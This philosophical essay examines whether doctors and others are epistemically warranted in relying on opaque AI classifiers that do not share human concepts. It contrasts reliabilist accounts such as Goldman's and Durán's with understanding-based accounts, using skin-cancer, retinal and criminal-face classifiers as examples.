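# Must an AI Share Human Concepts for Reliance on Its Judgments to Be Warranted?

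## What the question asks: reliance, warrant and shared concepts

Doctors, lenders and courts now act on judgments made by AI systems, many of which do not categorize things as people do. A neural network learns from examples which properties of its input, called features, to use in its computations. These features need not correspond to anything people have a word for. Whether that should trouble someone deciding whether to believe the system is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Philosophers debated versions of this question, about instruments and expert testimony, long before anyone built a neural network.

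Suppose a system labels magnified photographs of skin lesions "malignant" or "benign", and is right more often than dermatologists. Its developers have looked for the image features behind its labels but cannot name them. A dermatologist examines a patient's mole and thinks it is harmless, but the system labels it "malignant". Is the dermatologist justified in believing the label and acting on it?

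Hospitals already use systems like this. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one called DERM has gone live across 18 health service trusts in the south east of England, where it discharges patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist. The evidence does not fully support the stipulation that the system is right more often than dermatologists. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies that collected their data from patients in ordinary care. AI detected 80.9% of melanomas and dermatologists 78.6%, a difference well within the uncertainty of the data. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) describes a larger test, which compared three AI systems with 652 physicians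 on standardised cases. The best system was clearly better than the physicians at telling benign from malignant lesions, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of cancers caught and the share of harmless lesions cleared) of 0.82 against 0.65. But doctors with more than ten years' experience caught more of the cancers and did slightly better, 74.2% to 72.2%, at choosing among nine diagnoses.

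The system in the case is a specialised image classifier because general chatbots do worse at this task. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) tested two leading chatbots and an image network designed in 2015 and fine-tuned on skin photographs. The network diagnosed 62% of 200 biopsied lesions correctly, compared with 42% for the chatbots.

### Reliance, warrant and trust

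Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts Sanford Goldberg's definition, on which relying on something to behave in a certain way means acting on the supposition that it will. The supposition need not be a belief. In the sense that matters for the lesion case, relying on an AI system means believing or acting on its output without independently establishing that the output is correct. A dermatologist who reads "malignant" and books the patient for cancer surgery relies on the label for the diagnosis, while one who takes a biopsy and waits for the laboratory result relies on it only for the decision to take the biopsy.

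Warrant is what makes a belief, or reliance on a source, epistemically justified and not merely lucky or convenient. Someone who catches a cancer early because a horoscope advised having a mole removed is lucky, but their reliance on the horoscope was not warranted. A hospital short of dermatologists has a good practical reason to use an AI system that labels moles, but the shortage has no bearing on whether a given label is true. A warranted belief can still be false. If a system is right 95 times in 100, a doctor may be fully justified in believing even the labels that turn out to be wrong.

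Many discussions of medical AI refer to trust, which most philosophers consider richer than reliance. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) cites the common view that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, and gives an alarm clock and a climber's belay rope as examples of things people merely rely on. In influential work from the 1980s, Annette Baier identified the extra factor as the other party's goodwill. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies her account to argue that AI systems bear patients no goodwill and have no motive to act in their interests, so a patient can rely on such a system but cannot trust it as one trusts a clinician. The same paper also mentions a distinction based on expectations, in which relying on people means predicting what they will do and trusting them means judging that they ought to do it.

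Not everyone accepts the conclusion. Ferrario points out that goodwill-based accounts of trust fit some cases badly. In an example from the philosopher Richard Holton, a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Ferrario would keep the word "trust" for AI as a measure of how efficiently people rely on a system, which depends partly on how little they have to monitor it. *Honesty and Its Limits* doubts that a tool can have the commitments and obligations that would make it trustworthy, but allows for systems that people treat as fit to be trusted.

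The dermatologist's problem can be addressed without settling this dispute. If the label is wrong, the patient may feel betrayed by the doctor or the hospital and may hold them responsible, which are matters of trust. Whether the doctor had adequate grounds for believing the label is a question of warranted reliance, and the same question applies to relying on an object such as a rope.

### Opacity

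A system is opaque when people cannot survey or follow the steps from its input to its output. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, read those elements as the steps of a justification and identified two ways a person can fail to know them. The person may have no access to the steps because the machine generates and discards them too fast, or may have access but too little time to check them all. A programmer who knows the processor's circuits and writes a program that prints one line can account for every step, so the program is not opaque to that programmer, though it may be to someone else. A process is essentially opaque to people if their finite time and minds make it impossible for any of them to survey it.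 An image classifier with millions of learned numbers is opaque in this stronger sense, even to its developers.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, distinguishes opacity about how an algorithm behaves in general from opacity about which of its many elements mattered for a particular output. A dermatologist might learn that dark pigment tends to raise the system's score without knowing what raised it for a particular mole.

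Opacity is different from the absence of human concepts. If a network were small enough, a person could check all its arithmetic in an afternoon. Nothing in it would be opaque, but the person might still have no word for what any of its sums measured. A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, uses human concepts and is still partly opaque. It is a neural network that first predicts named concepts, such as the irregular border of a skin lesion, and then computes its verdict from them alone. A dermatologist can follow the last stage, but no one can follow the whole computation that finds an irregular border among the pixels.

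### Three grades of conceptual match

Conceptual match is agreement between a system's concepts and those of its users, and it comes in three grades. Output match holds when the system's output label refers to the same thing as the user's corresponding word. Feature match holds when the features the system computes with correspond to human concepts. Reasoning match holds when the system links those features to its verdict in ways a competent human would recognise as reasons.

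The lesion case as described has only output match. The system applies "malignant" to the lesions that a pathologist would call malignant, but nobody can say how it gets from the pixels to the label. A real example is a network trained to predict sex from photographs of the retina. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it scores them in the right order about 97 times in 100. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists cannot tell the two apart better than chance. Researchers have tried to find the features responsible using heat maps and quantitative analysis, but *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* acknowledges that these features remain elusive.

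If the developers had trained the lesion system on dermatologists' decisions to cut lesions out instead of on laboratory results, it might use irregular borders and uneven pigment and weigh them as a dermatologist would, so that its features and reasoning both matched a dermatologist's. But its label "malignant" would pick out the lesions that doctors remove, which is a larger class than the malignant ones. One study in the pool that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues assembled made a similar substitution by counting a dermatologist's decision to excise as a diagnosis of melanoma. By that measure, the dermatologists appeared to correctly identify only 29.3% of the harmless lesions as harmless.

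Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, mention a cruder failure, in which a classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of its wolf pictures. That classifier would score perfectly on a set of pictures in which every wolf, and no other animal, stands in snow. So a high score establishes output match only if the test cases separate what the user means from whatever happens to accompany it.

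An AI system can rely on features that people understand and still reason differently from people. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five systems that classify skin lesions. They generated pairs of altered photographs, one that a system scored as benign and one as malignant, and had two dermatologists record the differences. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every system, and it nearly always counted towards melanoma, as it does for dermatologists. The systems also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the image. Anyone can understand those features, but few dermatologists would accept a photograph's colour balance as a reason to suspect cancer.

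Surgical skin markings are a starker example. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which these markings raised a certified network's melanoma scores, and the share of harmless lesions it cleared fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. A marking does carry some information, since a doctor presumably found the spot suspicious, but it isn't information about the skin itself.

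Reasoning match therefore presupposes feature match, while output match can hold or fail regardless of the other two. Match is also partial in most real systems, and hard to establish. Rahman and colleagues built an image generator with an adjustable control for each of seven items on a dermatological checklist, so they could turn one item up and see how a classifier's melanoma score changed. Turning up pigmentation raised the score on average in all 21 classifiers they tried from two collections of images. But the same control changed the reading for another item, a blue-whitish veil over the lesion, more than twice as much as it changed the reading for pigmentation. The classifiers were responding to something the control changed, but the experiment could not show that it was pigmentation alone.

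### What it is to share a concept

"Sharing a concept" is ambiguous, and these grades only partly show how. A concept has a content, which is what it refers to. It also has a cognitive significance, which is how its referent appears to the thinker. Two concepts have the same cognitive significance when it is obvious to the thinker that they refer to the same thing. A concept also comes with a conception, which is the information the thinker associates with it, such as beliefs, typical examples and remembered instances.

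A dermatologist and a patient who both speak of melanoma refer to the same disease, so their concepts have the same content, but their conceptions hardly overlap. The dermatologist's includes growth patterns, a checklist and hundreds of remembered lesions, while the patient's may be little more than a dangerous mole. They still understand each other. Concepts with the same content can also differ in cognitive significance. If the lesion system returned "class 4" instead of "malignant", and class 4 contained exactly the malignant lesions, the content would be the same, but a doctor could read "class 4" without realising that it meant cancer.

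Output match is agreement in content. Feature and reasoning match are closer to agreement in conception, because they concern the information available to the system and how the system uses it. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer 2025) shows that differences in conception cause their own problems between people and AI systems. If a person asks for a poster that appeals to a five-year-old, an AI system may supply cartoons and bright colours when the person wanted fewer words and bolder shapes. The person and the system attach different attributes and priorities to the same phrase.

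The wolf classifier's label may have referred to snow, so that output match failed, or it may have referred to wolves all along but been applied on poor evidence. To decide between these descriptions, we need a theory of what determines the content of a machine's labels. We also need such a theory to assess the argument that chatbots can share human concepts through their use of human language.

### What match might do, and for whom

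People who say that an AI system should share human concepts may be making any of three claims. The strongest is that shared concepts are necessary for warrant, so without them no number of correct diagnoses would justify the dermatologist in believing the system's label. A weaker claim is that shared concepts are one source of warrant among several. On this view, learning that the system responds to uneven pigment would add to the dermatologist's grounds, but a long track record (a past rate of correct outputs on a stated kind of case) could make up for not knowing this. The third is that shared concepts are useful for other purposes, such as teaching students or explaining a decision to the patient, whether or not they contribute to warrant.

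Evidence for one of these claims is often offered as evidence for another. For example, the ink result shows that a classifier can depend on something irrelevant to the disease. A doctor who learns of this has a defeater, which is information that removes the warrant for believing the label on a marked lesion. This supports the modest claim but does not establish the strong one, because testing the classifier on marked and unmarked skin is enough to expose the fault. That test compares labels with diagnoses and requires no account of the system's concepts.

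Each claim also needs a grade. On any view, reliance is hard to warrant without output match, because a label that picks out something other than malignancy cannot have a record of being right about malignancy. A user who discovered what the label did pick out could still rely on it for that. The serious disagreement is over feature match and reasoning match.

Warrant may be relative to a person, as opacity is, so a developer's grounds for relying on a system do not automatically become the patient's. The developer has the code and the test results, though DeGrave and colleagues describe the reasoning of such systems as opaque even to the people who build them. The professional user sees a label and perhaps some published figures, and what those figures justify depends partly on the user. In the comparison that McNulty reports, doctors in their first year of reading such images chose correctly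 among the nine diagnoses 59.1% of the time, so a system that scored 72.2% was plainly more accurate than they were, but it was not more accurate than the most experienced doctors. The patient usually has neither code nor figures and relies on the doctor, who relies on the system. Where a system discharges patients without a dermatologist, they rely on it without that intermediate judgment.

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer understands the process. On this view, the dermatologist may rely on the system's label if the system is reliable, and evidence from outside the algorithm can show that it is, as in Durán's computational reliabilism.

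According to understanding-based views, reliance on a system's output is warranted only if someone can understand why the system gave it, using concepts that person has. Defenders of these views think that if nobody can understand the lesion system's outputs this way, the dermatologist isn't warranted in relying on them, however good the system's record.

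## The reliabilist case: a reliable source is enough

Reliabilists disagree. Their theory is older than the systems in question, and its first examples were eyesight and memory.

### Goldman's process reliabilism

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, wanted to explain why people ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified, not to propose stricter standards. Suppose a dermatologist's notes contain good evidence that a mole is harmless, but the dermatologist believes it is harmless only because the patient is a friend. The belief fits the evidence and may well be true, but it isn't justified, because wishful thinking produced it.

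Two older theories have trouble with such cases. Foundationalists hold that justified beliefs rest on basic ones that need no support, and coherentists hold that justified beliefs support one another. The Information Philosopher's *Alvin Goldman* quotes a later summary in which Goldman says that justification depends on a person's beliefs at one moment in these theories, but on how a belief came about in his own. Defenders of the older theories can reply that the dermatologist must also base the belief on the notes. But a belief is based on evidence only if the evidence helped cause it, so they concede that a belief's history matters.

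On Goldman's theory of process reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know that it does. A child who sees a dog is justified in believing that a dog is there, though the child knows nothing about retinas and could not defend eyesight against a sceptic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes Goldman's 1979 paper as a turning point in the field. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, credits the theory with explaining how justification relates to truth in terms that fit a scientific picture of the world.

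In the lesion case, the theory implies that whether the dermatologist's belief is justified depends on how often beliefs formed by reading the label are true. That figure varies with the cases one counts, because the process that forms any belief belongs to many types (philosophers call this the generality problem).

### Durán's version for algorithms

Durán applies the theory to algorithms. On his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time, and it includes the practices by which people specify, code, use and maintain the program. Durán contrasts this with justification by transparency, which requires someone to show how the algorithm reached its output.

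Nobody can tell whether a system is reliable just by looking at it, so Durán describes three types of indicator of reliability. He compares them to the reasons scientists rely on a microscope: its makers applied the laws of optics, its user knows what to look for, and other scientists can judge what the user reports.

The first type is technical performance, which covers accuracy, error rates, data handling and output testing. Developers of a system that predicts the course of a disease can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Failures also count, as with Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses after its makers had tested it too little. The error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from causing harm. Durán treats each of these facts as an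 indicator of unreliability.

The second type is computer-based scientific practice, which concerns how well a system draws on expert knowledge and established science. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers. A team led by Richardson used it to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and the system identified baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. The system stores known relations between drugs, genes and diseases in a graph. The team could see from the graph that baricitinib inhibits a protein called AAK1, which should make it harder for the virus to enter cells, and that some rival drugs lacked baricitinib's other useful effects.

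Durán calls the third type the social construction of reliability. Scientists try to replicate a system's results, argue over them and compare them with what they already accept. After Richardson and colleagues announced the system's recommendation of baricitinib, Favalli warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, such as herpes. Richardson's team largely agreed that this was a danger for some patients and accepted limits on when the recommendation held.

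Durán gives no formula for weighing the indicators. He says they come in degrees, that their relevance depends on the context, and that old ones can lose their standing. He also leaves open what to do when they conflict. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same system is reliable, and the theory would give them no way to settle it.

### From a record to a propensity

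A track record alone does not make a system reliable in Durán's sense. He follows the philosopher William Alston, for whom a reliable method "would usually deliver favorable results over an appropriate range of cases". Reliability is thus a tendency to give true outputs, even in cases that may never arise. A coin that happened to classify ten moles correctly would have a perfect record without having this tendency, while a well-made system has it before building any record. Durán points out that developers can also manufacture a good record by selecting the input data and adjusting the system's settings until the score is high.

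A doctor has the record and wants to know the propensity. Statistics can say how far the one supports the other. Suppose the lesion system has labelled *n* lesions, the cases are independent, and every label was correct. If the system's true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

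(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. A system with an error rate above this bound would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty.

After 100 lesions without an error, the bound is about 3%, and after 300 it is about 1%. At 1%, a hospital that used the system on 20,000 lesions a year could still expect up to 200 wrong labels. The bound on missed cancers is looser, because only malignant lesions count towards *n*. If 30 of the 300 lesions were malignant, a system with no errors so far could still miss almost one cancer in ten. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. The cases must also be independent, so ten photographs of the same mole don't count as ten cases.

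Reliabilists find track records attractive because the calculation requires no knowledge of how the system works. But the result holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, and only if the test measured the right thing.

### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors have long relied on drugs' tested effects without knowing how the drugs work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before its mechanism was known, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London argues from such cases that if medicine can responsibly use a drug because of its tested effects, it can responsibly use an opaque system because of its tested accuracy. Theunissen and Browning (2022) quote and discuss his argument in *Putting explainable AI in context*.

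Another part of the argument is that explanations in medicine have often been wrong, and trusting them has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial early because people taking the supplements had more cancers and more deaths. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical development never win approval, though each had a theory behind it. London grants that a structural engineer can justify a design by explaining it, because engineers know the relevant causes well. Medical knowledge is rarely that complete, so he gives careful testing priority over explanation.

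The drug cases show that people can be warranted in relying on something without knowing its mechanism. How far they support relying on a particular AI system depends on how that system was tested. A randomised drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug. Many tests of image classifiers measure only whether the labels match a reference diagnosis on stored photographs, which is weaker evidence about what will happen in a clinic. London himself asks for trials in clinical practice, comparison with existing care and continued monitoring, and would limit each system to the tasks for which it has passed these checks.

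Critics have mostly attacked his further claim that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate black boxes, and that designers have reason to take this preference into account. A very accurate system does little good if doctors ignore it. This is a reason to build interpretable systems, but it doesn't settle whether a doctor who did follow the black box would be warranted in doing so.

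London's argument concerns tools. Scientists also depend on one another, and some philosophers think this kind of dependence requires more than reliability. A physicist who uses a colleague's measurements cannot check every step, so she trusts the colleague, who can be held to account. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that opaque AI breaks this arrangement because, if nobody can understand everything a network learned in training, there is nobody to trust for that part of the work.

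Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, offers AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, as a counterexample. Its makers had entered it in a contest whose organisers withheld the laboratory results until the predictions were in. Ortmann argues that scientists may rely on such a system if researchers have compellingly established its reliability for the context in question, and if those researchers are trustworthy. Scientists still need to trust people, but only those who did the tests. On this account AI creates no new problem, because scientists already depend on colleagues to calibrate instruments that they themselves do not understand.

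AlphaFold2 is a favourable example because laboratories can check its predictions by determining protein structures independently. A biopsy can similarly check the lesions that a skin system labels malignant. But few doctors would biopsy the lesions it clears, so the cancers it misses may be found late or never. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) takes a position between Koskinen's and Ortmann's. It accepts that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge despite its opacity, but holds that predictions alone count as scientific knowledge only if they can be derived from established principles. That condition goes beyond reliability, though scientific knowledge may require more than warranted reliance does.

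### A classifier of criminal faces

Durán's main example of accuracy without justification comes from *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, in which Wu and Zhang (2016) defend their attempt to identify criminals from their faces. They collected identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men. The 730 photographs in the criminal group came from the police, and 330 of these showed wanted suspects. The other 1,126 came from the internet. The best of their four classifiers, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.954, which means that, given one photograph from each group, it scored the one from the criminal group higher about 95 times in 100. The network classified 89.5% of the faces correctly, though Durán takes the AUC to mean that it classified about 95% correctly.

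Durán rejects the classifier anyway. He argues that what counts as a crime depends on law and society, and that the network used the categories "criminal" and "non-criminal" in isolation from everything researchers know about crime. He calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis". In his view, the network did well on technical performance but failed on the other two types of indicator.

This concession goes too far, because the technical evidence was itself poor. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) points out that one group of photographs came from the police and the other from the internet. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore match the label perfectly, and a network could score well by detecting it.

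They demonstrated the danger with a simple classifier. They labelled a set of American mugshots "criminal" and a set of ordinary photographs from another collection "non-criminal", and trained the classifier on 60% of the images. It labelled 95.86% of the remaining images correctly. They then gave it 689 photographs from a third collection, of people who were very unlikely to have criminal convictions, and it labelled 63% of them "criminal". The classifier was good at telling the first two collections apart, since chance can hardly explain its accuracy on the nearly 1,400 images in the first test.

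Wu and Zhang had tried to rule out such errors. When they shuffled the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing. This shows that the network had not simply memorised its photographs, but not that it had learned anything about crime, because shuffling the labels also breaks their connection with the source of the photographs. They also added visual noise to mask traces left by particular cameras, and accuracy fell to 76.9%, still well above chance. But this noise would not remove a difference in expression or social class. Wu and Zhang admit that they could not control for class, and expect that their classifiers would have done worse if they had.

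They also supply another reason not to believe a positive result. They put the network's rate of true positives at 89%, its rate of false positives at 7% and the crime rate in China at 0.36%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a man whom the network labels criminal is a criminal is

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044.

More than 95% of positive labels would be false. So even if we accept the measured rates, a reliabilist needs no theory of crime to reject the practice of believing those labels.

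### Whether human concepts come back in

Durán's reason for the rejection is open to an objection. If a system's accuracy counts only once someone has connected the system with accepted concepts and theories, then human concepts seem to be necessary for warrant, and computational reliabilism would itself be an understanding-based view.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether the algorithm itself must have the concepts or only the people who assess its outputs. Durán allows two ways for belief in the results of data analysis to be warranted. The first is for the algorithm to implement scientific models, principles or categories, as BenevolentAI does. This comes close to requiring feature match, and the lesion system would fail. The second is for the relevant scientific community to assess the outputs afterwards using what it knows, in which case only the assessors need the concepts.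 Pathologists must know what malignancy is and how to test for it, but nobody needs a name for the features inside the network. Theunissen and Browning, drawing on the philosopher Emily Sullivan, add that doctors detect melanoma mainly by how it looks, so it makes sense that a system trained on pictures of skin could detect it too. This background knowledge links the input to the diagnosis without explaining the network's own features.

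Such knowledge may matter because it is evidence of reliability. If nothing we know about crime suggests that it shows in a face, a high score at identifying criminals from photographs is more likely to come from a flaw in the data, and we should demand a better test before believing it. On this view, enough good testing could make up for the missing theory. For example, anyone can check the retinal network's predictions of sex against the patients' records, and if the photographs of men and women come from the same clinics, a difference in source cannot explain the network's success.

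The other possibility is that justification consists partly in a connection with established science, so that no test could replace it. Durán declines to say whether his indicators have a property that confers reliability or are only a means of conferring it. Some of his remarks favour the stronger reading. He writes, for example, that an algorithm cut off from scientific concepts is unlikely to deserve scientific credentials "regardless of its predictive accuracy". The objection succeeds on that reading. A reliabilist who takes the first reading avoids the objection, but must then take a well-tested face classifier seriously. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that a more convincing test might use pairs of identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record.

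They don't expect any classifier to pass, because of the label itself. A man could be photographed before he first thinks of a crime, after he decides on it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. No way of dividing these photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" matches a change that his face could plausibly show. Laws also vary by place, so the same marijuana user may be a criminal in one American state and not in another. This is a doubt about output match, which reliabilists also need.

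Sharing features with humans would not have made the classifier reliable. Wu and Zhang found three measurements that differed between their two groups: the curve of the upper lip, the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, and the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth. Anyone can understand these measurements, but a faint smile could alter two of them.

### The clairvoyant

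Another standard objection, listed in Olsson's *Reliabilism*, grants that the source is reliable. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but he has no other reason to believe this. According to simple reliabilism, Norman's belief is justified. BonJour thought it plainly irrational, since from Norman's own point of view it is no better than a hunch.

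The AI version of this case is more realistic. A dermatologist finds an unlabelled program on a clinic computer, feeds it a photograph and reads "malignant". The program is right 95 times in 100, but the dermatologist doesn't know where it came from and has seen no test results. Most people would say the dermatologist is not justified in believing the label.

Some reliabilists accept that Norman is justified and attribute the contrary intuition to our knowledge that real clairvoyants are frauds. Goldman already had a condition that might exclude Norman. It says that a reliably formed belief is justified only if the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led them to give it up. Norman could have reflected that he had no idea where his belief came from, and perhaps he would then have dropped it. But BonJour stipulated that Norman has no evidence against his power,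 so this reply works only if the mere lack of a known source is enough to defeat his justification. In the 1990s Goldman suggested that people judge a belief by comparing its source with processes they already regard as good or bad. Clairvoyance resembles the bad ones, which explains the reaction to Norman but doesn't show that the reaction is correct.

The fourth reply requires the believer to have some reason to think the source is reliable. It fits the dermatologist's case best. If a colleague shows through a sound test on several thousand patients that the program is reliable, it becomes reasonable for the dermatologist to believe the label, even without learning anything about the program's features. So the clairvoyant case supports requiring evidence of reliability, but does little to show that shared concepts are needed. This reply gives up part of Goldman's original theory, which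 did not require the believer to have such evidence.

### Who has to hold the reasons

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism has already taken this step. Because Durán and Formanek required explicit reasons for thinking a process reliable, Schmidt and Blatt call the theory a hybrid, in which a belief needs a source that is in fact reliable and a responsible person also needs grounds for thinking that it is.

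They add that the process being assessed includes the user. Suppose a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the robot's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process with one user and an unreliable process with another. A medical system's accuracy in the laboratory is not enough to determine whether a particular doctor is justified in believing its label.

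Schmidt and Blatt also hold that the required reliability rises with the moral stakes. Philosophers dispute whether practical stakes can affect justification, but a stricter threshold does take more testing to verify. If a hospital will tolerate at most one missed melanoma in 1,000, a system would have to detect about 3,000 melanomas without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it meets that standard. Even the largest tests of skin systems seldom include that many.

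Few doctors, and even fewer patients, could assess such a test properly. Schmidt and Blatt therefore propose dividing the epistemic labour, so that certifiers examine the system and its use and everyone else relies on their word. Theunissen and Browning reach a similar view from medical practice. They consider Durán's framework essential but too focused on what engineers do in the laboratory. They want the institutions that build and deploy a system to explain to doctors why it will work in their clinics.

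The dermatologist now needs a reason to think that competent and honest people have checked the system, rather than a reason for the particular diagnosis or even a full grasp of the test results. The dermatologist also needs a reason to rely on the certifier. Schmidt and Blatt look for it in public standards and in the scrutiny that free speech makes possible. That reason is weak when a manufacturer pays for the certificate and keeps the test data secret.

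Certifiers can't treat the system as a complete black box either. Schmidt and Blatt propose that developers give them a "construction model", which lists the main components and design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Certifiers need this information to work out what kinds of error to look for. They might learn that a skin-diagnosis system was trained mostly on data from light-skinned patients, and test it on darker skin, even if nobody had a name for any of the features it uses.

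## The understanding-based case: someone must be able to follow the judgment

Certifiers can design better tests for a system if they know how developers built it, but understanding-based views also require that someone be able to say why the system called a particular mole malignant.

Few authors put the demand in terms of shared concepts. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. The literature refers to explainability, transparency and interpretability, often without distinguishing them. An argument from any of these to shared concepts needs two more premises. The first is that people can understand an explanation only if it uses concepts they have. The second is that an explanation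 is accurate only if the system computed with the things the explanation mentions. An accurate explanation that a dermatologist can follow therefore requires feature match. If the dermatologist must also recognise the explanation as a good reason for the diagnosis, it requires reasoning match. The thesis that shared concepts are required is a reconstruction, and someone who asks only for transparency is not committed to it.

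Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, come close to stating it. They hold that a meaningful explanation must name the main clinical features behind an output, give the reasoning in medical terms, and state the model's known limits or error rates for patients of that kind. The features and the reasoning correspond to feature match and reasoning match, while error rates belong to a track record. But Ibrahim and Hudson ask what British clinicians owe a patient after something has gone wrong, not whether a belief was justified. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, likewise defend explainability as part of a fair procedure for allocating scarce resources such as livers.

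### Reasons a doctor can grasp

The simplest argument about warrant starts from responsibility. A responsible doctor must be able to give reasons for a diagnosis: the facts about the patient and the steps that lead from them to the conclusion. A doctor who takes a diagnosis from an opaque system cannot give these reasons, so the doctor's belief is not warranted.

*What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* defends the premise about responsibility by arguing that medical professionals should be able to trace the steps of a diagnosis, or at least reconstruct them afterwards. If the whole argument were sound, it would show that reasoning match is necessary, because a list of features alone would not reveal those steps.

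The argument is weakest in its claim about what the reasons must be. What makes a mole malignant is different from what gives someone good grounds for believing that it is. A patient who reads a pathologist's report has excellent grounds for believing the diagnosis, even though she cannot follow the pathologist's work. Similarly, a dermatologist can fully grasp "this system was right about 95 in 100 lesions like this one" as a reason to believe the system's judgment. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, accept reasons of this kind and conclude that accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient.

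Blackman and Veerapen also compare opaque AI to clinical practice guidelines. About half of the recommendations in these guidelines rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, yet doctors use them responsibly by weighing them against everything else they know about the patient. Some authors liken opaque AI to MRI scanners, which most doctors do not understand, but Blackman and Veerapen reject that comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics. By that standard, the comparison with guidelines is imperfect too, because the experts who wrote a recommendation can usually say why they made it.

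A defender of the argument can therefore weaken it to require only that someone further up the chain have the reasons, even if the doctor does not. On this version, a patient may rely on a pathologist because the pathologist could explain the diagnosis, but nobody could explain the lesion system's label.

### Human experts are opaque too

This retreat assumes that experts can explain their judgments, but often they can't. An experienced dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at a glance without being able to say how. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) discusses a version of this objection from Bearman and Ajjawi, who conclude that medical students should learn to work with opacity instead of trying to see inside the black box. Hanhart and Zohar agree that human expertise is opaque, but think a colleague still differs from a model in three ways that matter for diagnosis.

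People can question a colleague and hold the colleague responsible. A radiologist who cannot say why a nodule looks malignant can still consider a rival reading, or admit to having missed an earlier scan. These answers bear on warrant insofar as they help show whether the radiologist is right. Responsibility bears on it less directly, by giving the radiologist a reason to be careful, and any benefit should show up in the radiologist's track record. Companies and hospitals can also be held responsible for the systems they sell and use, which is why Hanhart and Zohar consider these organizations proper objects of trust.

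A model's mistakes also affect whole groups of patients in every hospital that runs it, whereas a doctor's come largely from personal blind spots and fatigue. Hanhart and Zohar give the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used and which missed 67% of septic patients when outside researchers tested it. If two doctors each miss one melanoma in ten, independently, and both read every photograph, they will both miss only one melanoma in a hundred. A model that misses one in ten will still miss one in ten if it is run twice on the same photographs. Real doctors learn from the same textbooks, so their mistakes are not fully independent, but the contrast still holds. It is a reason to test a model separately on each group of patients and to keep a second, different source of diagnoses, but not to require that the model share anyone's concepts.

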